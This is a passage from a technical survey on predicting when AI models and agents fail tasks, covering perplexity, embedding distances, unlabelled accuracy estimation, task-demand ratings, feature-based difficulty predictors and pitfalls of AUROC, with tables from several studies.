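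The same relative distance can also correspond to very different failure rates. In the farthest 5% of the search's versions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 42%.

### A wrong answer with almost perfect perplexity

The scores for response perplexity in the last table were slightly below 0.5, which means that wrong answers had, if anything, lower perplexity than right ones. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can miss an error almost completely. Their theorem concerns the perplexity of the correct answer given what the model has written so far, not the perplexity of the prompt.

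The task is to copy a string of N zeros and ones. The theorem assumes a transformer with one of the usual ways of encoding token positions, which always outputs the more likely bit. It also assumes that the model can correctly copy every opening segment of some endless string, and that it gives each correct bit a probability above 1/2 by some fixed margin. The proof has four steps:

1. By a theorem of Pasten and colleagues (2025), changing a small enough share of the input symbols, other than the last, changes the model's output probabilities by less than that margin.
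2. Flip one bit of a string that the model copies correctly. The changed share is 1/N, which is small enough once N is large.
3. Every bit of the original string still has a probability above 1/2, so the model outputs the original string. That is now a wrong answer, because it misses the flipped bit.
4. The average surprisal of the correct answer includes one large term, for the flipped bit. The term has a fixed upper limit because software doesn't let probabilities reach exactly zero, so its contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

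Suppose the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001 and every other correct bit 0.999. The perplexity is then 2.0 for a 10-bit string and 1.008 for a 1,000-bit string, compared with 1.001 for a string that the model copies perfectly.

The researchers saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s that ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the perplexities of the two kinds of string converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed.

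The theorem shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are. But the averaging in step 4 is a problem for prompts too. If one word in a long bug report changes what the fix has to do, the report's perplexity and average vector barely change. The average also hides which tokens a model responds to. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few decisive words, and found that a model's accuracy on a task was not correlated with how much of the perplexity difference came from those words.

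### When greater distance means lower risk

Distances can fail in a more troublesome way, by giving riskier items lower scores. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, found this in robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An image encoder processes the picture, and a language model then combines it with the instruction. They measured how far each camera image was from its ten nearest training images, using vectors taken either before or after the language model. They then averaged the distance over each attempt and computed its AUROC for predicting failure.

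| Distance | LIBERO (simulated tasks) | LIBERO-plus (altered versions) | Pen lid (real robot) | Ethernet (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, before the language model | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbours, after the language model | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis, before the language model | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

With an AUROC of 0.31 on LIBERO, the score is still informative, because reversing it would give 0.69. But the same reversal would lower the AUROC on the Ethernet task from 0.76 to 0.24, so no single direction works for this layer. Taking the vectors before the language model avoids the problem on these four sets of tasks.

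The best formula also differs between studies. Nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance in every column here, but did worse than it on the mathematics, finance and engineering templates. This may be because correct answers to one template form a single cluster, which an average and a covariance matrix describe well, while images from many stages of many robot tasks don't form one.

These robot scores are not available before the attempt either, since they average over images taken while the robot works. After a robot drops something, the images show an unfamiliar scene, so the failure itself causes part of the distance. Distances also rose as attempts went on, even in successful ones, so if failed attempts lasted longer, that alone would raise their average. For single images, AUROC on LIBERO was 0.70 when distance was measured before the language model and 0.40 when it was measured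 after.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, explains how a reversal can arise. His task is to score hateful, toxic or spam messages higher than normal ones, not to predict a model's failures. He describes each message by nine numbers that record how a small language model's internal representation of it changes from layer to layer, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a collection of normal messages.

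On hate speech, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than guessing. Saghir also trained a classifier on labelled examples using the same nine numbers, and it reached 0.644. So the numbers contained information about the type of message, but distance ranked the messages the wrong way.

The reversal happens because a group of unusual texts can be tightly clustered. For any group, the average squared distance from the reference is the sum of two terms:

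average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread of the group around its centre

Suppose that, in one dimension, normal texts are centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unusual texts are centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average squared distance from 0 is 1 for the normal texts but only 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 for the unusual texts, even though their centre is farther out. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is about 0.38.

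In the hate speech and toxic chat data, the unusual group did have a more distant centre and a smaller spread. Saghir tested the explanation by moving the unusual group's points away from or towards their own centre until both groups had equal spread. AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic chat. On spam, where the unusual messages had been more spread out than the normal ones, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. These results support the explanation, but an evaluator could not correct the score this way, because moving the vectors requires the labels.

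In ten other evaluations, five scores were better than guessing and five were inconclusive. But when Saghir fixed the method before extracting the test data, he found two more reversals, with scores of 0.467 for toxic comments on news sites and 0.435 for ironic tweets. The language models in these tests had at most 4 billion parameters.

Failures concentrated in one narrow kind of item could produce the same pattern. Suppose most of the failures among the 500 programming tasks involve a single library. Those tasks would resemble one another, and if the library is only moderately unusual, many ordinary tasks would be farther from the familiar collection. Distance would then rank the failed tasks among the safer ones. The evaluator can catch this by checking, on tasks with known results, whether higher scores go with more failures or fewer. Over Saghir's four main datasets, using separate labelled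 examples to choose the score's direction raised the average AUROC from 0.575 to 0.625.

He also shows how much length can distort such scores. One score that he adapted from research on hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam, but this fell to 0.530 when he compared only spam and normal messages of similar length. For attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, the score's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.455. Another score's AUROC for spam rose from 0.528 to 0.805, so length can hide a real signal as well as create a false one. Matching on length also removes many messages from the comparison, which may account for part of these changes.

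### Failure rates of unlabelled test sets

Sometimes an evaluator needs only the failure rate over all 500 tasks. If the tasks have no tests or correct answers, running the model won't give that rate directly. Researchers call such a test set unlabelled, and in 2021 and 2022 they developed several ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy on one. Most of this work concerned images.

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* measures the distance between two whole sets of pictures. If the sets have average vectors μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the Fréchet distance is

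‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. To convert a distance into an accuracy, the method creates many altered copies of a labelled set, for example by rotating the pictures. It then fits a regression of the classifier's accuracy on the distance of each copy.

Average thresholded confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), estimates a classifier's failure rate on a new test set from its confidence in its answers. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of a labelled set, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 20% of its answers on that set fall below. If 35% of its answers on the new set fall below the same level, the estimated failure rate is 35%. In tests on several image benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found this method two to four times more accurate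 than earlier ones.

The remaining approach uses many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of many classifiers on a familiar test set against their accuracy on a shifted one. After a transformation of both axes, the points often lay close to a straight line, so a new classifier's accuracy on the first set predicts its accuracy on the second. Fitting this line requires labels for the second set. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that when the accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of classifiers give the same answer on the two sets tend to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the line can be estimated without them.

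| Method | What it uses from the new test set | Uses the model's answers to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution distance | The inputs, as vectors from the classifier's inner layers | No |
| Average thresholded confidence | The model's confidence on every item | Yes |
| Accuracy on the line | Labels and the answers of other models, to fit the line | Only those of other models |
| Agreement on the line | The answers of several models | Yes |

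Only distribution distance is a single number that describes the inputs. The two methods that use the model's own answers don't need labels, but they still require running the model.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such estimate can be right in general without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old. Suppose all the labelled pictures were taken by day and all the new ones at night, and the classifier answers "dog" to every night picture. If every night picture is a dog, the failure rate is 0%, and if every one is a wolf, it is 100%. The labelled data, the new pictures and the classifier's answers are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate in both, and that estimate must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

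The general argument has the same form. Let p(y | x) and q(y | x) be two rules for how likely each label y is for a new input x, both consistent with everything the evaluator has observed and assumed. Consider a classifier f that picks, for each x, the label for which p(y | x) − q(y | x) is largest. Its accuracy under p minus its accuracy under q is the average over the new inputs of

max over y of (p(y | x) − q(y | x))

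Each rule's probabilities add up to 1, so the differences between the two rules add up to 0. Wherever the rules disagree, the largest difference is therefore positive. This makes the two accuracies differ, so no single estimate can match both. Accuracy can be estimated for every possible classifier only if the assumptions allow just one rule for the labels.

One sufficient assumption is that the labels depend on the inputs in the same way as before and that the labelled data cover every kind of new input. An evaluator with unfamiliar tasks can't count on that coverage. The result applies even more strongly to perplexity and distance, because they use less information than the model's answers provide. The methods can still work on the shifts that occur in practice, but the result implies that success on past shifts can't guarantee success on the next one.

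### Estimates for language models

Both methods that rely on a model's answers are harder to apply to language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applied the agreement method to several fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model. Varying the random starting values of the copies' final layer reliably produced the line, but varying the order of the training data or the choice of training examples did not. Copies of the same model can make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy.

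Confidence is also harder to use when the answer is a long text instead of a single label. In the template experiments of Mondorf and colleagues, the model's average confidence over its response had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56. If confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers, accuracy may fall without changing the share of low-confidence answers, and a threshold would not detect the drop. This evidence covers only versions of the same problem, and confidence in the final answer alone might work better. The copying theorem covers a more extreme case, in which the model outputs the original string in place of the altered one. The model can be highly confident in every bit of that output, so a confidence threshold would count the wrong answer as correct.

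Developers need labels to compute perplexity on the correct answers, but they often use it to compare models when accuracy is hard to measure. Veličković and colleagues tested it on parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of familiar length, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

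They attribute the reversal to confidence. For a yes/no task, suppose a model is right a share a of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c. Then

ln(perplexity) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence has a perplexity of 2.0. One that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a perplexity of 1.65, so choosing the model with the lower perplexity would mean choosing the one that fails twice as often. Perplexity penalises confident errors heavily, and those are more likely on unfamiliar data.

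Few methods estimate a single overall failure rate better than a small labelled sample. If the evaluator runs the model on 100 of the 500 programming tasks, chosen at random, and checks the answers, the standard error of the estimate is at most 5 percentage points, well below the typical error of GPT-5's forecasts from written descriptions of benchmarks. The sample also gives the evaluator the results needed to check whether this model fails more often as perplexity or distance increases.

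## Descriptions with many features and what they add

An evaluator who has run the model on 100 of the 500 programming tasks can average the results, and can also use them to fit a predictor that takes several numbers per task. The best reason to use several numbers is that tasks can be hard in different ways and models have different weaknesses. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives an example with four abilities, measured on the same scale as the demands that tasks place on them. A model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task needs more of the second ability than the model has. It should pass a task with demands (0, 1, 3, 1), although the total demand is 5 in both cases.

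### Rating what an item demands

The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026. The preprint has rubrics for 18 demands. Eleven concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's minds. Five concern knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have already appeared on the web or in textbooks, and volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items per level. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can solve an item at one level as at the level below. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess is wrong, for example 75% on a question with four options.

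GPT-4o rates one item against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. The researchers applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per demand by hand and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

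To draw a model's ability profile, the researchers run it on all the items and analyze each demand separately. At each level of that demand, they keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this leaves 3,785 items and gives an ability of 4.3.

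Unlike an IRT ability, this figure depends only on one model's results, so it doesn't change when new models come out. But the fit also includes an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which has half the total weight. Abilities above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption.

The profile can explain a failure, but the researchers' main predictor doesn't use it. They train a separate random forest for each model on the 19 numbers and the model's passes and failures. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the items. Each tree sorts items into groups of similar items through a series of yes/no splits, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. A tree's estimate for an item is the share of successes in that item's group, and the forest averages its trees' estimates. Successive splits let one demand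 matter more when another is high, which a weighted sum can't do.

### Demand levels against the raw text

The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, and compared the ratings with two predictors that use only the item's text. One is a random forest that receives the average of the text's word vectors, and the other is Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in parentheses. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates across groups of items with similar predicted probabilities. An error of 0.011 means that predictions are off by about one percentage point on average. The averages over models give more weight to the more accurate models.

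| Test items | 19 ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Held-out tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Held-out benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks items as well as the ratings do, although its probabilities are less accurate. It also took 300 GPU hours for each model under test, while the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed. The ratings have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar material. The word vectors did worse than guessing on held-out benchmarks, probably because the forest had learned which topics were associated with failure in the old benchmarks, and those associations didn't hold in the new ones.

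Even with ratings, the predictions became much worse for some models on held-out benchmarks. AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, compared with a drop from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. The researchers blame a shortage of items hard enough to make the strongest models fail reliably. That shortage would matter even more for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

The items were also cleaner than an evaluator's own would be. The researchers began with 21,996 and removed more than a quarter, mostly because the answer key looked wrong, the question looked ambiguous or two models graded GPT-4o's answer differently. Removing the items with conflicting grades may be one reason GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models.

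The main results include no predictor that uses a single demand, but the researchers report that the six most important of the 19 numbers predict almost as well as all of them, so most of the description is redundant for prediction. Testing volume alone would be especially informative because volume estimates the logarithm of human completion time, the number METR uses. The ratings and results needed for that test already exist.

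### Many features, one difficulty

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge and colleagues use many features in a different way. They first fit the Rasch formula to past results, which gives every task a difficulty b. They then use ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict b from a list of task features f:

predicted difficulty = w · f + c

where w holds one weight per feature and c is a constant. An agent's chance of success on a new task is σ(θ − predicted difficulty). For the agent's ability θ, they add one number for the language model and one for the scaffold. This lets them combine leaderboards that share few complete agents but many models and scaffolds.

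This method predicts one difficulty for each task, the same for every agent. The experiment therefore tests whether several features give a good estimate of the one number that the Rasch formula needs, not whether a task needs several numbers.

Each task is described in two ways. The first is a set of 15 feature ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 rates 12 features, such as the specialised knowledge required, how specific the bug report is and how complex the reference solution is. GPT-5.4 works as an agent in the task's environment and rates the other three, such as how widely the necessary changes are spread. The second description is an embedding, a long vector that an open-weight language model computes from the task and its reference solution.

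The four benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Pro, which has harder bugs from more varied projects; GSO, where the agent must make a program faster; and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The constant in the table is the agent's average success rate, except in the last two rows, where it is the average for the agent's language model. The ceiling is a Rasch fit that includes the held-out results.

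| Test (AUROC) | Constant | Embedding | 15 ratings | Both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, held-out tasks | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out tasks | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO, held-out tasks | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, held-out tasks | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| SWE-bench Pro, held-out benchmark | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
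| GSO, held-out benchmark | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The constant beats 0.5 only because some agents are stronger than others. On SWE-bench Verified, the combined features close a little over half of the gap between the constant and the ceiling. On held-out tasks from the other three benchmarks, they close 30% to 41%. The ceilings are high, so one difficulty number per task is enough to predict these results well, but the features don't estimate that number accurately enough.

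On both held-out benchmarks, the 15 ratings alone did better than the ratings and embedding together. Ge and colleagues compared each predictor with the constant but did not compare the predictors with each other, so the difference could be partly due to chance. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, because an embedding reflects a task's subject and wording, which may correlate with difficulty in the three benchmarks used for fitting but not in the fourth.

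The features also depend on information that isn't always available. With ratings based only on the problem statement, AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786. It rose to 0.797 with ratings of the repository added, 0.833 with the tests and 0.845 with the reference solution. On GSO, the solution alone raised AUROC from 0.728 to 0.774. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the problem statement by itself did almost as well as all the information together, at 0.789 compared with 0.799. But the Terminal-Bench prompt also gave Claude the benchmark's label of easy, medium or hard for each task. This label is a scalar descriptor, and Ge and colleagues don't report how well it predicts failure by itself.

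Some of their choices probably inflate the held-out results slightly. They picked the embedding model from 17 candidates by its score on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks. The candidates' scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.824. They also chose 15 of 28 ratings by hand, keeping those that were useful across benchmarks. They selected the ratings using a different random split from the one in the final test, but the tasks were the same.

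The choice of rater can matter more than the features. On GSO, the combined predictor reached 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6's ratings, 0.746 with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and 0.701 with GPT-5.4's, which is no better than the constant. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the choice of rater made little difference.

Ge and colleagues made their most accurate predictions without task features, for new combinations of a language model and a scaffold that had each appeared separately in the fitting data. On SWE-bench Verified, predicting from the task's pass rate among other agents gave an AUROC of 0.852. Using the fitted difficulty together with the two-part estimate of the new agent's ability raised it to 0.930, against a ceiling of 0.949. When past results exist, other features can add very little to one number per task and a good estimate of the agent's ability.

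### Software tasks described by 54 measurements

Features can come from a deterministic program instead of a language model's judgement. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) used 54 such features in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*. Their data came from one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, which attempted 45,769 tasks an average of 4.8 times each. The agent passed every attempt on 49.8% of the tasks, failed every attempt on 32.5% and had mixed results on 17.7%.

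Several predictors were trained on four fifths of the tasks and tested on the rest. The best ones, which combine many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.863 for predicting whether at least one attempt at a task would succeed. Their Brier score was about 0.13, compared with 0.219 for always predicting the average, and they explained about 41% of the variation in pass rates. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, had an AUROC of only 0.750.

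| Features | Number | AUROC | Share of pass-rate variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution (size and spread of the edits) | 13 | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Repository (size, folders, tests) | 14 | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Wording of the issue | 27 | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Solution and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All | 54 | 0.863 | 40.6% |

Half of the features describe the wording of the issue, and adding them to the other half barely improves the predictions. Al-Haque and Johnson argue that wording matters more for moderately difficult tasks. When the predicted chance of success was close to the average, 70.3% of tasks had a wording feature among the five that most affected the prediction, compared with 6.8% of the hardest tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 27 wording features, one can easily reach the top five when the other features have small effects. Even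 for the moderately difficult tasks, the most influential solution or repository feature typically had about 2.5 times the effect of the most influential wording feature.

They suggest that part of the unexplained variation is randomness in the agent, because it passed some attempts and failed others on 17.7% of tasks. Randomness can't be a large part, though. If every task had five attempts, chance would account for only about 5% of the variation in pass rates, while the predictors leave 59% unexplained. Most of the missing information is therefore about the tasks, and better features could in principle capture it.

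Repository features gave a strong result, but the AUROC could be considerably lower on tasks from new projects. Al-Haque and Johnson assigned individual tasks, rather than whole repositories, to the training and test sets. With 1,553 repositories and about 29 tasks in each, most test tasks come from a repository that also supplied training tasks. Features such as a repository's exact size in bytes can identify it, so the trees may have learned which repositories this agent often fails on rather than what makes a repository hard. That would also help explain why logistic regression, which can't single out one repository as easily, did much worse.

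The three most influential features were the number of lines the solution deletes, the number of separate blocks it edits and the average distance between those blocks. Together they accounted for 29% of all the features' influence on the predictions. This doesn't show how well any of them would predict alone. Such a calculation divides influence among related features, so a predictor that used only one of the three might lose less accuracy than the 29% suggests.

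### Asking the model several questions about itself

A self-rating depends on the model as well as the item, since two models can rate the same question differently. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with six other self-ratings. After answering a question, the model rated effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and the question's relevance to its goals from 1 to 10, and then rated its confidence. They tested 12 models on 38 tasks, divided into a standard set and a hard set.

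In these main tests, the ratings come after the answer, so they can help a user decide whether to trust it but can't prevent a wasted attempt. They are useful here because confidence alone serves as a one-number baseline.

The table gives the gain in AUROC over confidence, in percentage points. The middle column uses whichever single rating worked best for each model, usually effort or ability. The last column combines all seven ratings with gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees.

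| Models and tasks | Best single rating | All seven ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, standard | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| Open-weight, standard | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Proprietary, hard | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Open-weight, hard | 8.9 | 16.9 |

Much of the apparent benefit of combining seven ratings comes from replacing confidence with a better single rating. For proprietary models on standard tasks, the best single rating did better than the combination. The columns come from separate analyses, and picking the best rating for each model after seeing the results inflates the middle column. Still, on the hard tasks the combination gained 4 to 8 points more than the best single rating, so the other ratings probably add some information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that combining ratings helped more on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks.

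The way to combine the ratings has to be learned from known results. A plain average of the ratings had an AUROC 7 to 12 points lower than confidence alone, because ratings such as pleasantness are weak predictors of whether an answer is right.

In a smaller test, six models assessed their confidence, effort or ability, or all three, before choosing whether to attempt each hard question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 28.2% of questions when it had to answer them all. Among the questions it chose to answer, it was right on 35.2% after considering confidence, 39.4% after considering effort and 41.5% after considering all three. DeepSeek V3.2 also improved most with all three, but for the other four models the advantage of all three over confidence alone was less than 2 points.

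A model can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers just by answering fewer. F1 is a better measure of its choices because it also falls when the model declines questions it would have got right. Considering effort alone gave Claude a slightly higher F1 than considering all three (0.594 against 0.579), and gave DeepSeek a clearly higher one (0.546 against 0.479).

### What the features had to beat

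Most of these tests don't compare a long description with a good short one on the same items, so they can't show that the long one is worth having.

| Test | Numbers per item | Simplest comparison | One-number baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* | 19 ratings | The model's average accuracy | No |
| Ge and colleagues, new tasks and benchmarks | 15 ratings, an embedding or both | The average success rate of the agent or its language model | No |
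| Ge and colleagues, new agents | One fitted difficulty | The task's past pass rate | Yes, but no task features |
| Al-Haque and Johnson | 54 measurements | The same prediction for every task | No |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 7 self-ratings | Confidence | Yes, but mostly after the answer |

The three "No" rows show that the features contain information about failure, but not that an evaluator needs all of it. None of the three includes measured human completion time. The closest comparison is still Kwa and colleagues' test of messiness factors alongside human time.

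A fair test would fit the same kind of predictor twice to the same tasks, first with one number and then with all of them. Al-Haque and Johnson could use lines deleted as the single number, and Ge and colleagues could use the difficulty labels in Terminal-Bench. The six-feature result and the repeated success of effort alone suggest that the first few numbers provide most of the predictive accuracy.

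### What the extra numbers cost

*General Scales* reports that rating 50 items on one rubric by hand took 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, rating the 500 programming tasks on all 18 rubrics would take 90 to 180 hours. A language model can do it in 9,000 short calls, and the evaluator can reuse the ratings for every later model. Ge and colleagues' repository ratings take more computation because an agent explores each task's environment for up to 100 messages, which can require nearly as much computation as attempting the task.

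Every extra feature also adds a weight that must be learned from results. Al-Haque and Johnson trained on 36,615 tasks, and the forests for demand levels used more than 14,000 items per model. An evaluator with only 100 results could easily fit 54 weights to noise. They would do better to use a few features, or to take the weights from a larger collection of similar tasks and check them against the 100 results.

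The reference solution is the hardest input to obtain for a new task. Benchmark writers usually have one for each task and can easily measure its length, but a user deciding whether to give an agent a new bug doesn't have one yet. In Ge and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Verified, using only the problem statement and the repository lowered the AUROC from 0.845 to 0.797.

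## Tests on unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks

An evaluator who fits a predictor to 100 of the 500 programming tasks needs to know how well it predicts failures on the other 400, or on tasks from a source on which nobody has run the model. Predictors with many features tend to lose much of their advantage on tasks from a new source. The choice of score also matters, because some common scores make a predictor look good even if it uses no information about individual tasks.

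### What to leave out of the fitting data

Ge and colleagues distinguish four kinds of results that a researcher can hold out, and each one answers a different question.

| Held out | What the fitting data still contain | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single results | Other agents' results on the same task | Filling gaps in a table of results |
| Agents | Other agents' results on the same tasks | Predicting a new agent's failures on an old benchmark |
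| Tasks | Results on other tasks from the same benchmark | Predicting failures on new tasks of a familiar kind |
| A whole benchmark | Results on other benchmarks | Predicting failures on unfamiliar tasks |

Only the last two rows test whether a descriptor works before any model has attempted the task. In the first two rows, the predictor can use how often other agents passed the task.

Pacchiardi and colleagues fixed the split between training and test data in advance so that nobody could choose one that gave favorable results. Predictors are trained on part of MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, and tested on its remaining questions and on BIG-Bench Hard.

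Held-out tasks can still be too easy a test if they are closely related to the training tasks, as can happen in Al-Haque and Johnson's random split of tasks from shared repositories. The 500 programming tasks would have the same problem if many of them came from a few projects.

Using a language model to make forecasts adds another risk, because its training data may include the results. Park and colleagues checked this for GPT-5, which forecast benchmark scores from written descriptions. Its average error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points on results published after its training data ended. The error was 15.1 points on benchmarks that first appeared in the same paper as the result, so memorization explains little of its accuracy. The forecasts were also more accurate than a simpler method that converted each description into a vector and averaged the scores of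 the most similar ones. That method's error on the 2025 results was 21.2 points, barely better than always guessing the average.

### Why AUROC rewards knowledge of the agent

AUROC can be high for a predictor that treats all tasks alike. Suppose a predictor gives task t the difficulty b̂ₜ, and agent a has ability θₐ. The higher θₐ − b̂ₜ is, the likelier the predictor considers success. Take a random successful attempt, by agent a on task t, and a random failed attempt, by agent a′ on task t′. AUROC is the chance that the success gets the higher value:

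AUROC = P(θₐ − b̂ₜ > θₐ′ − b̂ₜ′) = P(θₐ − θₐ′ > b̂ₜ − b̂ₜ′)

with ties counting as half. Now let the predictor give every task the same difficulty. The right-hand side of the inequality becomes 0, and

AUROC = P(θₐ > θₐ′).

A predictor that uses only each agent's overall success rate has an AUROC above 0.5 whenever some agents are better than others, because the stronger agents produce more of the successes and the weaker ones more of the failures. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. A random success comes from the strong agent with probability 0.8, and a random failure comes from the weak agent with probability 0.8. If we pair random successes with random failures, the strong agent succeeded and the weak agent failed in 64% of pairs, which the predictor ranks correctly. In another 32%, both attempts come from the same agent, which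 is a tie and counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the predictor has no information about the tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer, who derived this result, measured the effect in their data on 5,230 tasks and 497 agents by keeping the agents' fitted abilities and replacing the tasks' fitted difficulties with worse ones. The last column gives the share of task pairs within the same benchmark that each set of difficulties orders correctly, counting ties as wrong.

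| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its fitted difficulty | 0.937 | 1.000 | 100% |
| The average of its benchmark | 0.806 | 0.519 | 0% |
| The same number for all tasks | 0.715 | – | 0% |
| Shuffled difficulties | 0.610 | −0.011 | 50% |

The fitted difficulties set the ceiling, an AUROC of 0.937. Using the same difficulty for every task closes more than half the gap between guessing, at 0.5, and 0.92, and using benchmark averages closes more of it. Shuffled difficulties do worse than the constant because they add noise to the differences in ability, but they still score above 0.5. A predictor could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.80 on a mixture of agents and benchmarks just by separating strong agents from weak ones and hard benchmarks from easy ones.

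Pooled rank correlation has a similar weakness. The benchmark averages have a correlation of 0.519 with fitted difficulty, even though they can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer therefore standardise difficulty within each benchmark by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Knowing only that a task comes from a hard benchmark doesn't help predict its difficulty on the new scale.

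### One number and 217 numbers on 17 benchmarks

The 17 benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, machine learning, web navigation, cybersecurity, office work and other areas. Krsteski and Meyer used ridge regression to predict standardised difficulty from several sets of features. For held-out tasks, they split the tasks into 50 parts of about 100 each and tested the regression on each part after fitting it to the other 49. For held-out benchmarks, they left out one benchmark at a time. The table gives rank correlations.

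| Features | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Length, the only scalar descriptor in the table, is the logarithm of the length of the task's description, including its environment and the actions available to the agent. It predicts very little, but it does no worse on held-out benchmarks than on held-out tasks. The full set's advantage over length falls from 0.31 on held-out tasks to 0.12 on held-out benchmarks. At a rank correlation of 0.225, the predicted ranks account for only about 5% of the variation in the true ones.

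The entropy set combines several summaries of how uncertain a model is at each token, so it is not a single number. Krsteski and Meyer found that measures of spread, such as the standard deviation, and measures of shape, such as whether entropy rises or falls along the text, improved predictions on held-out tasks over average entropy alone. An evaluator who computes only the average should therefore expect less than 0.193.

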